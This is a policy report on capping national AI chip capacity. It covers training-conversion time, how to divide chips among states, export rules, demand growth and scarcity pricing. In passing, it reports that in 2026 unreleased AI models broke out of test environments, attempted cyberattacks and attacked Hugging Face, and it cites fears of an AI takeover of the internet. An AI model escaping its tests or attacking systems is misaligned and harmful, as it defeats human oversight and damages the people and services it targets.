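A limit on capacity can be useful even when nobody can guarantee how a state will use the machines. The best-known example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal limited the number of centrifuges because one that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, even if inspectors have classified it as civilian. Iran reduced its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and agreed to enrich with only about 5,100 of them for ten years. The American government estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one weapon from two or three months to at least a year, giving other governments more time to notice and respond.

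The equivalent for AI is the time a state would need to complete a prohibited training run if it turned all its declared inference hardware over to training. Rearranging the European Commission's formula gives:

conversion time = C ÷ (N × H × U)

C is the size of the prohibited run, and the denominator is the useful speed of the country's chips. A million H100-equivalents at 40% of peak speed perform 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The table repeats the calculation for three ceilings and the training limits in four proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten list these training limits.

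| Prohibited run | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI agreement) | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre; *A Narrow Path*) | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |

The Iran deal aimed to give a year's warning of a bomb. To get the same warning of a run of 10^27 FLOP, negotiators would have to set the ceiling at about 79,000 H100-equivalents. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling would have to be 79, which no country would accept. A ceiling can therefore provide some warning of very large runs, but no useful warning of a violation of the strictest proposals.

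The shortest times in the table are unrealistic. No developer could divide a run among a million chips at many sites without losing efficiency, and preparing the software and data would take much longer than 42 minutes. But a state could secretly do most of the preparation in advance, and lower-precision arithmetic would make the run faster.

A large stock of reactor fuel would have shortened Iran's time to a bomb, because enriching uranium to that level takes more than half the work of enriching it to weapons grade. The deal therefore also limited Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. An AI developer could prepare in a similar way by training a model right up to the legal limit and saving the weights, or by using its inference hardware to generate text for a later training run. In reinforcement learning, having the text ready could remove most of the remaining time, though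 only for text that stays useful after the model changes. Inspectors have no way of finding saved weights or text that is comparable to weighing uranium.

Warning time also has to be longer than the time it takes to notice and act, and only continuous monitoring would be fast enough. If states updated their chip registers only every 90 days, the longest interval the superintelligence draft allows, a state with a ceiling of a million could start a run of 10^27 FLOP the day after one update and finish two months before the next.

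Slow connections between groups of chips would help more than any realistic cut in the ceiling. If they made training a hundred times slower, the 29-day run would take about eight years. To train faster, a state would first have to install faster networking equipment in view of the cameras, and the installation time would add to the warning time. The Iran deal similarly required surplus centrifuges to be stored under IAEA supervision. A treaty could have inspectors store fast networking equipment away from the chips.

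Even then, the warning time lasts only as long as the agreement. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, and by early 2023 a senior American defence official said Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in about twelve days. Hardware that is physically bad at training would better preserve the warning time if an agreement ended. Scher and Thiergart estimate that manufacturers could develop such chips in one to four years, but warn that some of the chips now sold for inference can train models without much modification. A state that had only chips bad at training would have to obtain different ones before it could switch to training, and chip tracking might reveal the attempt. It could still use its existing chips to generate training text.

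## Dividing the total among states

Even with an agreed unit and inspectors to count the chips, governments would have to decide how many each state may have. They could set equal ceilings, fix a ratio between states, give each state a share of the existing stock, or divide the total by population or economic output. No AI treaty proposal sets national totals, so none includes a rule for dividing them. The evidence therefore comes from a 1922 naval treaty, some American export rules and calculations based on current chip stocks.

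### Who has the chips

Customs records suggest that the United States has 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 and China about 10%, which leaves 18% for all other countries. China's share includes chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Multiplying that total by each share gives 12.3 million for the United States, 1.7 million for China and 3.1 million for the other 190 or so countries.

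The Chinese figure is the least certain. An older estimate, Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, covered large clusters in May 2025 and put China's share at 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese cluster data as a lower bound, because the data cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. If the estimate of roughly 1.3 million for the rest is right, the total could have been anywhere from 1.6 to 2.9 million.

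If a state's future allowance depends on its present stock, it wants inspectors to find every chip before it signs, even if it would want to hide chips from them once the ceiling is in force. Under such a rule, China would have to choose between admitting to smuggled hardware and accepting a smaller allowance.

### What each rule would give

The table divides a world total frozen at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. It uses rounded population shares (4% for the United States and 17% for China) and shares of world economic output at market exchange rates (26% and 17%, respectively). Where a rule covers only the two largest holders, the rest of the world keeps its existing capacity.

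| Rule (millions of H100-equivalents) | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of existing stock | 12.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Ratio of 5 to 3 between the US and China | 8.8 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Equal ceilings for the US and China | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Shares of economic output | 4.4 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Shares of population | 0.7 | 2.9 | 13.5 |
| Equal ceilings for all 193 UN members | 0.09 | 0.09 | 16.9 |

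The world's stock has grown since that count, but every figure in the table would grow in proportion.

Sharing the total by existing stock is the only rule under which no state has to give up chips. The United States would gain most, because the treaty would make its lead permanent. China would refuse for the same reason, and so would any country that has not yet built the capacity it plans. The rule also rewards states for adding capacity quickly before the baseline date. According to Stanford HAI, world capacity has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022, so postponing that date by six months would let the average state declare 1.8 times as much. A state that expected a treaty could do better than average by buying early and keeping obsolete chips running until the count.

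Negotiators could remove that incentive by choosing a baseline date that has already passed. But at this rate of growth, a baseline just one year old would require states to scrap about 70% of their chips.

A fixed ratio is less sensitive to the date, since last-minute purchases don't change the proportions set in the treaty. But negotiators tend to start from existing strength when they choose the ratio, so states still benefit from building capacity beforehand. At a ratio of 5 to 3 in favor of the United States, the United States would give up 29% of its hardware and China could triple its own.

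Under equal ceilings for the two countries, the American cut rises to 43% and China could have four times its present stock. Neither country would gain anything by building early. The United States could avoid the cut if both ceilings were set at the American level, but then a treaty meant to restrain computing would allow China to add 10.6 million H100-equivalents, raising the world total by 62%.

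A higher ceiling is also of little use to a state that cannot get the chips to fill it. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the figure could be around 1% if Huawei has no access to foreign memory. China could therefore fill an allowance of 7 million only if the United States and its partners sold it most of the shortfall, which present export controls are meant to prevent. China would want a promise of supply along with the allowance, so the two sides would have to negotiate the ceiling and the export controls together.

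Dividing by economic output would favour Europe. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have around 5% of the world's computing by 2031, although it produces about a fifth of the world's output. The United States would lose 64% of its stock and face a dispute over how to measure output. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, the United States produces about 15% of world output and China about 20%. The American allowance would then fall to 2.6 million, below China's, which would rise to 3.4 million.

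Dividing the total by population is the easiest rule to defend as fair, but the United States seems least likely to accept it, since it would lose 94% of its chips. India would gain the most, with an allowance of about 3 million chips. Governments can hardly change their populations before a treaty takes effect, so the rule would not encourage a rush to secure larger shares. However, most of the total allowance would go to countries without the power stations or the money to use it, and they would want to sell or lease the unused part.

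An equal ceiling for every state would be about 89,000 H100-equivalents. The United States would have to scrap 99% of its stock and China 95%, and more than 16 million H100-equivalents of allowance would go to countries that mostly have few chips. No state with a large stock would sign. The United States has, however, adopted an equal national cap for other countries.

### The naval ratios of 1922

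The Washington Naval Treaty is the best-known case of rivals agreeing to unequal totals. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed it in February 1922 to stop a race in building capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Article IV limited the total tonnage of these ships that each could eventually have:

- United States and British Empire: 525,000 tons each
- Japan: 315,000 tons
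- France and Italy: 175,000 tons each

Japan thus accepted 60% of the American figure after asking for 70%. Its chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, judged that Japan could not win a shipbuilding race against a much richer country. In return, Japan got Article XIX, under which the United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in large parts of the Pacific. This made it harder for the other two to use their bigger fleets near Japan.

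Basing each state's share on what it already has gives states a reason to finish projects before the count, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows. The American opening proposal counted ships already in service and would have scrapped most of those still under construction. It listed the new Japanese battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished, but Japan had commissioned the ship just before the conference and refused to scrap it. To keep the ratio between the fleets, the treaty let the United States complete two more battleships and Britain build two new ones. Such disputes would be far more common with chips, because a data centre can be filled in months and thousands of chips may still be in crates on the day of the count.

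The governments limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, and the navies responded by building cruisers up to that size. Another treaty, signed in London in 1930, set cruiser totals for the three largest navies. A ceiling that covered only specialised AI chips would create a similar incentive to build whatever fell outside it.

Many Japanese naval officers came to regard the ratio as a humiliation. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and at the next naval conference it demanded the same upper limit for everyone. The others refused and Japan walked out. The limits expired at the end of 1936.

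This record suggests that a weaker state may sign a treaty setting an unequal ratio for computing if the alternative is to fall further behind. Japan's limit held for over a decade, but a weaker state is unlikely to accept such a ratio permanently, particularly once it thinks it could do better without one.

### Whether China would accept second place

In September 2026, after unreleased models had broken out of test environments and attempted cyberattacks, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States must therefore be prepared to encourage a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade.

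Their premise rules out sharing by existing stock. Taken strictly, it also rules out any fixed unequal ratio, including the 5 to 3 that Japan accepted, but it would allow a ratio that narrows on a schedule. If the two countries moved from their present stocks to parity in equal annual steps over ten years, the United States would have 9.7 million H100-equivalents after five years and China would have 4.4 million. This would give China a date for parity and the United States time to reconsider. The plan's weakness is that the United States might use that time to withdraw before reaching parity.

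The threat they recommend would have some force, because Huawei's output is small and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. But the threat would only persuade China to negotiate if China believed that signing would end the pressure. Many of the American officials and companies who favour restrictions want to keep them whatever China signs.

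One argument is that a leader has no reason to trade away its lead. *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (The Steady State and Jenkins, 2026) argues that export controls exist to protect America's strategic advantages, even when that means losing commercial opportunities. The paper is about chip sales, but a treaty that cut the American stock of chips would give up more of the advantage than any sale. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) describes a version of the argument shared by Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls, who believe that AI may soon build its own successors without human help and that a lead held at that moment could be decisive. On this view, the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too, and tighter controls are the way to ensure that.

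The value of any agreed ratio to each side depends on what that side expects without a treaty. Rhodium Group projects the ratio of computing installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms. If Washington makes deals and lets Chinese firms rent American computing through American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5 to 1, or to 3 to 1 if Chinese chip production expands successfully. If Washington instead enforces strict controls, the ratio reaches 12 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it rises to 17 to 1 if Chinese production expands slowly, or falls to 5 to 1 if it expands successfully.

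The ratio of American to Chinese capacity is roughly 7 to 1 today. An American government that expected it to rise to 17 to 1 would see little reason to sign a treaty fixing it at 7 to 1, and a Chinese government that expected it to fall to 3 to 1 would see none. If each side were pessimistic about its own prospects, both might prefer 7 to 1 to waiting. Each government's confidence in its own industry therefore makes agreement harder, whichever side turns out to be right.

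If the United States cares only about its position relative to China, it has good reason not to trade away its lead, because any ratio that improves China's position worsens its own. That argument fails only if the United States wants something a lead cannot provide. The obvious candidate is slower development, which American officials might want if they come to believe that racing ahead is itself dangerous. Supporters of strict controls reply that the controls can slow China without a treaty. That may work for some years, but Rhodium Group's estimates for 2030 range from 5 to 17, which shows how much the result depends on Chinese factories that the United States does not control.

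### Caps set by a supplier

So far, the closest things to national allocations of AI chips are US export rules. The United States set these limits without negotiating with the countries they applied to, and it set none for itself. It could act alone because the most advanced AI chips use American designs or technology.

The first was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that administers export controls, issued in January 2025. The rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), divided the world into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally obtain chips for use in those countries without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained subject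 to strict controls. Every other country got an allocation for 2025 to 2027.

Each of these countries had the same allocation, which *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives as 790 million TPP. At about 15,800 TPP per H100, that is about 50,000 H100s. Another account of the rule gives an initial cap of roughly 32,000. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, would have had the same allowance as Iceland, with about 400,000.

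Two exceptions made the caps much looser than they looked. One, BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), let each recipient import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The national cap counted chips approved under licences, so these small orders appear to have fallen outside it. Thirty buyers could then have imported as much in one year as the country's allocation permitted in three.

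The second exception was for companies that met BIS's security standards. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips for these validated companies did not count against the host country's allocation, so an approved American cloud company could have built a large data centre in a capped country without using any of that country's allowance. The exception made sense for BIS, which wanted the caps partly to encourage companies to seek approval. In a treaty, it would defeat the ceiling, because the host could end up with many times its nominal limit.

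On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, so the caps were never tested. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* noted in early 2026 that the rule had still not been formally repealed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a later rule, in force since 19 November 2026, removed most of it.

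The other American rule resembles a fixed ratio. Since January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS has decided case by case whether to allow exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance, which it previously presumed it would refuse. An exporter must show that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of those to customers in the United States. The preamble applies that limit to the quantity shipped, while the regulation applies it to TPP, counted from the chip's first commercial sale in the United States. The two limits are equivalent for a single type of chip.

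If American customers had bought a million H200s, exporters could ship up to 500,000 to China. That 2-to-1 ratio covers only one product. It excludes the newer chips that American companies buy but China is not allowed to, as well as China's own chips and smuggled ones. The 50% rule also sets no upper limit on exports. Each additional eligible product would have its own 50% allowance, which would grow until American customers moved on to newer chips.

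Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. An independent American laboratory must test every shipment, at least by sampling, and the chips may not go to military users. Baker McKenzie says the policy appears to be tied to a 25% tariff that the chips incur when they pass through the United States on their way to China.

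The licences still seem to be available, since Rhodium Group's strict scenario of December 2026 includes rolling them back. But China can decline to buy the chips. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that the White House adviser David Sacks said, before BIS issued the rule, that China was "rejecting" the H200. Beijing preferred to rely on its own industry, even though that meant less computing in the short run.

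Both rules show that a supplier can count chips by country and type, and can tie exports to a formula. They are weak evidence of what states would agree to, because the capped countries had no say in their allowances and received no promise of American restraint in return. And since no treaty bound the United States, one administration could drop the previous one's rules within months.

### Host states

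Several countries with modest AI industries have large data centres that mostly serve foreigners. As *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, a machine's location does not determine who uses it. If chips are counted where they are located, dividing the total by existing stock would reward these countries for capacity they do not use. It would also encourage governments to attract as many foreign data centres as possible before the baseline date.

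Malaysia shows how uncertain such a baseline can be. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If negotiators relied on customs data, Malaysia might receive an allowance based partly on chips that had already gone to China.

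Hosts are also vulnerable to other countries' decisions. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for American-controlled chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other embargoed countries. The limit equals about 760 H100s, counted across linked sites. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting round export restrictions through data centres in third countries.

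According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. So a Malaysian company may need a licence for the same chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without one.

The rule on large leases would leave hosts room under their ceilings for their own needs, but they would still bear some of the danger of housing the data centres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly draw the attention of adversaries who want to harm a rival. A host government might reasonably ask for something in return, such as a guaranteed amount of computing for local universities and hospitals.

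### States with almost no chips

Dividing the total by existing stock would give most countries an allowance close to zero, with no prospect of more. They would have little reason to join, and a country outside the treaty could offer to host companies' extra chips.

The simplest remedy is a minimum allowance for every state. Giving 10,000 H100-equivalents to each of the 191 UN members other than the United States and China would take 1.9 million, or 11% of the world total. Those 191 countries already have more than that between them, but much of it is in a few countries that would not want to give it up. At 50,000 each, roughly the Diffusion Rule's figure, the minimum would take 56% of the world total. The United States and China would then have to give up almost half of what they own, even if no other country held more than the minimum.

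The lower figure is probably enough to begin with, since that much hardware could run up to 100,000 copies of the model in the earlier example. That would cover a good deal of public administration and research in a small country. But many governments could not afford enough chips to use even this allowance, and a foreign company would be willing to install its own. If one company did so in fifty countries, it would control half a million H100-equivalents, so the lease rule would have to apply to small allowances as well as large ones.

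The chip-making countries could also impose ceilings on these states without their consent by refusing to ship more chips. That would be quicker than negotiating with 191 governments, but it would recreate the second-tier status that the United States cited when it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, and inspectors would still need those governments' permission to enter.

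## What growing demand does to a ceiling

However governments divided the total, companies would soon want more hardware than they were allowed. A fixed ceiling permits more output each year as chips and models improve, but demand has grown even faster. A ceiling can therefore be too high to contain a danger while still being too low to meet the economy's needs.

### Tokens, chips and money

Google's figures are the clearest public record of token use. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google's products processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, 330 times as many. Growth slowed from about 49-fold in the first year to 6.7-fold in the second.

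Those totals include AI summaries that users did not request. Traffic through Google's API, which other companies' software uses to call its models, is a better guide to what customers want. Google (2025) reported API traffic of 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, and a year later it was nearly 32 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports a 40% rise in the latest three months, a rate that would multiply traffic 3.8 times over a year.

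The table compares growth in demand with growth in hardware and spending. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. The figure for all providers comes from the research firm Exponential View, via Epoch AI. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives the figure for the chip stock.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
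| Tokens on OpenRouter | 20 months | 27-fold |
| Tokens at all providers | Year to early 2026 | About 10-fold |
| Tokens across Google's products | May 2025 to May 2026 | 6.7-fold |
| Tokens through Google's API | Third quarters of 2025 and 2026 | 4.6-fold |
| World inference capacity, for a model of fixed size | Current trend | 3.4-fold |
| World stock of AI computing | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| Capital spending of five large companies | Third quarters of 2024 and 2026 | Almost 2-fold |

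Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that demand was probably growing faster than supply, but called the comparison highly uncertain. Token counts combine text that models read with text that they write, and cheap tokens from small models with expensive ones from large models. Dubach reports that open-weight models account for 19% of tokens but 4% of spending in large companies. Supply may also have grown faster than Epoch AI's trend. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measured capacity for running AI agents, and its growth happens to match that of Google's API traffic exactly.

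There were still signs of shortage. Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes developers who took usage limits and blocked tools as evidence that computing was scarce. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, considers the shortage temporary. He attributes it to sudden demand in early 2026 from a single use, software development, and expects a trillion dollars or more of new data centres to relieve it. If he is right, the market will correct the shortage by building more capacity, which a ceiling would prevent.

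Dubach reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026 and $560 billion in the first nine months of the year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested $51.4 billion in the third quarter, or 121% of the cash from its operations (Rijo 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of debt. It has also promised future payments of $1.08 trillion, some of them due after 2031 (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That total may include more than computing, but a company with such obligations would lobby hard against a treaty that stopped it from installing what it had ordered.

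Each quarter the world adds more hardware than it did the quarter before, but this growth has slowed. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone went from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is about the same as the estimate for all of China that this report used earlier to compare ways of dividing the total.

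Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of this hardware that runs finished models. The two-thirds figure in the title of Knight (2026), *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*, comes from Positron AI, which sells inference hardware. "Workloads" could mean jobs, chip-hours or operations, and the share could be very different for each. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates for the five largest developers, but these combine research and inference. In 2025 Epoch AI did separate the two for OpenAI, and attributed about $2 billion of OpenAI's roughly $7 billion in 2024 computing costs to inference. That share has probably risen since. The uncertainty matters most for a ceiling on inference hardware alone, because negotiators would not know how much hardware it covered when they signed.

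### A ceiling fixed at today's stock

Suppose that without a ceiling, customers would use four times as many tokens each year, slightly less than the growth of Google's API traffic. Suppose also that each unit of capacity produces twice as many tokens each year. If a treaty freezes the hardware at today's level, then after t years

share of demand met = (2 ÷ 4)^t

| Years after the freeze | Tokens customers would use | Tokens the hardware can produce | Share met | Hardware needed to meet it all |
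|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | All | Today's stock |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Half | 2 times |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | A quarter | 4 times |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | An eighth | 8 times |

Small changes to the assumed yearly growth rates have large effects because they compound. If output per unit of capacity tripled each year, capacity at the ceiling would still meet 42% of demand after three years. If demand instead grew tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's rough proxies suggest, capacity at the ceiling would meet less than 1%. Efficiency might also improve more slowly for the best models than for the rest. Dubach cites an estimate by MIT researchers that the cost of running the newest models on standard tests rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because each generation is larger and reasons for longer.

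Demand depends on price, and part of the growth in tokens has happened because tokens got cheaper, so an unmet eightfold demand does not mean that seven out of eight customers would go without. Economists measure this effect with the price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. Dubach cites a study of OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure data by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues that found short-run elasticities "just above one". At exactly one, halving the price doubles the tokens sold and leaves total spending unchanged. In Dubach's example, a bank has $2 million a year to spend on AI review of its contracts. If the price falls tenfold, the bank reviews ten times as many contracts for the same $2 million.

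Elasticity also works in the other direction, and gives the price at which a restricted supply would sell:

price ÷ cost = (1 ÷ share of demand met)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

With an eighth of demand met and an elasticity of one, tokens would sell for eight times what they cost to produce. But because each chip's output has doubled three times, that cost would be an eighth of today's, and customers would pay about the same per token as they do now. For its $2 million, the bank would review as many contracts as it does today, instead of eight times as many.

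This would make the early years of a ceiling easier to bear than "one eighth of need" suggests. On average, people would keep the services they already had. However, the elasticity estimate comes from a market where customers could switch suppliers, whereas a ceiling would affect every supplier in the country. If the true elasticity were one half, the price would be 64 times the cost, or eight times today's price.

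Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, customers with valuable uses, such as programming, would bid up the price of the most capable models, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. Smaller models have been catching up quickly with the previous frontier models, so everyday users might notice little difference.

### Who gets the scarcity price

Suppose one H100-equivalent costs $2 an hour to own and run, and earns $2 an hour today. In the third year of the freeze, with an elasticity of one, it would produce eight times as many tokens, sell them at today's price, and earn $16 an hour. Economists call the extra $14 an hour, or about $123,000 a year, a scarcity rent, meaning income that exists only because the rules keep competitors out.

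If governments gave permits to whoever owned chips on the baseline date, the rent would go to the large cloud companies. Model developers that lease their hardware would pay it and pass on what they could to customers. If a company rationed its service instead of raising prices, as Anthropic did with its quotas, the customers it served would keep the benefit. Governments could collect the rent themselves by auctioning permits. Chip designers would get some of it in any case, because buyers would pay a very high price for a chip that produced more tokens per counted FLOP/s. Designers would therefore have a financial incentive to develop chips that make the ceiling less effective.

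The rent also makes cheating more profitable. An H100-equivalent bought for $30,000 takes about twenty months to earn back its purchase price at $2 an hour, and eleven weeks at $16 an hour. At the higher price, a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, around the size that satellites might miss, would bring in $1.4 billion a year instead of $175 million. Smugglers have already taken hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents into China because export controls made chips scarce there, and a ceiling would create a similar scarcity wherever it was binding.

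Leaving the agreement would be even more profitable. A country that withdrew could install as many chips as it could buy and sell tokens over the internet to customers in the remaining member countries, at up to eight times its costs. The rule that counts rented hardware against the renter's state would not cover these sales, because a customer who buys answers through an API does not rent a particular machine. Members would have to count purchased tokens too, or forbid their companies to buy them from outside the agreement.

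The companies that hold permits, however, would profit from the ceiling as a group, much as oil producers profit when OPEC restrains output, so they would want their governments to stay in the treaty. They would also oppose any increase that let in competitors. New York limited the number of its taxi licences in 1937, and by 2014 a single licence had sold for over a million dollars, which gave owners a strong reason to oppose new ones. OPEC's members have nevertheless often exceeded their quotas, because each profits most when the others comply and it does not.

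### The politics of autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed that development should slow, but President Trump rejected a slowdown.

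Amodei's plan has three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. None of the steps limits how many chips a company or country may use to run models.

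Slowing frontier AI development would probably increase inference. A company that trained less could use its spare chips to serve paying customers. AI company leaders can therefore support pacing without giving up the revenue their investors expect, whereas a ceiling on inference would limit that revenue directly.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) came closest to addressing inference. It proposed five principles for American legislation, among them "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Since AI systems that do research run on inference hardware, such a limit might restrict that use of the hardware, but it would not limit total capacity. Amodei also calls a pause in development infeasible and undesirable, and wants the United States to maintain export controls while it talks to China. Those controls would make a ceiling much harder to negotiate,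 since China would want chips in return.

Governments did less than the executives asked for. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators, but was voluntary. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in mid-September that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. The two governments then agreed on the dialogue, the incident channel and, in Shenzhen in November, human involvement in military decisions. A military could follow that rule while running any number of AI copies, as long as a person approved their recommendations. No official agreement from that autumn covered inference capacity.

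By contrast, voters in ten US states sided against data centres on nearly all of the 41 local measures to restrict them that CNBC counted on 3 November 2026. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. In polls, most Americans say AI is developing too fast. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

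This is real support for restraint, though not clearly for a ceiling. When a town refuses a data centre, the company usually builds it in another town, and the country's total barely changes. If enough towns refused, companies would have to build more slowly or abroad, and the United States would be restraining itself with no promise from China in return. People who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast may also be thinking of new models, lost jobs or their children's chatbots. More than a billion people use Google's Gemini app every month, but no poll cited here asked respondents to weigh a slower pace against tighter limits on their own use.

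The two pressures could still combine to produce a treaty. A government already facing local resistance to construction might find a ceiling agreed with China attractive, because it would lose less by signing. But it would have to explain the ceiling in terms of utility bills and power stations as much as superintelligence, and local voters would expect the limit to apply to data centers in their county.

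### Ceilings that bend

A treaty could relieve the pressure by letting the limit rise. The simplest way is to write a schedule of increases into the text, for example from one million H100-equivalents to 1.5 million and then 2.25 million. Capping each state's annual growth at a percentage would do almost the same thing. If every state could add 50% a year to what it had, the United States, with 12.3 million, could add about 6.2 million in the first year, and China, with 1.7 million, about 0.9 million.

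Under a schedule, a state that falls behind keeps its right to the full amount. Under a growth limit, a state that skips a year's growth starts the next year from a smaller base, so every state has a reason to build as fast as the rule allows. A schedule is the better design because it avoids that incentive and because negotiators can use it to narrow the gap between rivals.

Other designs work through the price. Governments could charge an annual or hourly fee for each H100-equivalent instead of setting a limit. Or they could keep a ceiling but promise to sell extra permits at a stated price, which economists call a safety valve. The table applies each design to the same example in its third year, with hardware that costs $2 an hour and an elasticity of one. The last column shows how long each design has delayed the growth of output, compared with no limit.

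| Design | Hardware in use | Price of one H100-equivalent hour | Who receives the part above $2 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | Today's stock | $16 | Permit holders | 18 months |
| Ceiling that rises 50% a year | 3.4 times | $4.74 | Permit holders | 7 months |
| Ceiling that doubles every year | 8 times | $2 | Nobody | None |
| Fixed ceiling, extra permits at $5 an hour | 2.3 times | $7 | Permit holders and the seller of the extra permits | 11 months |
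| Fee of $5 an hour, no ceiling | 2.3 times | $7 | Whoever collects the fee | 11 months |

A ceiling improves safety by creating delay, and in this example that delay requires a large sacrifice. Even a fixed ceiling lets output grow eightfold in three years. A ceiling that rises by half each year, which seems strict compared with the world's recent growth, provides seven months of delay. Holding the number of running copies constant would require lowering the ceiling each year, so every concession to demand moves it away from that aim.

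Tradable permits change who uses the capacity without changing the total. A company that earned little from its chips could sell its allowance to one that earned more, so the shortage would fall on the least valuable uses, or at least on those that earn the least. Within one country, this is mostly better than giving each company a fixed share.

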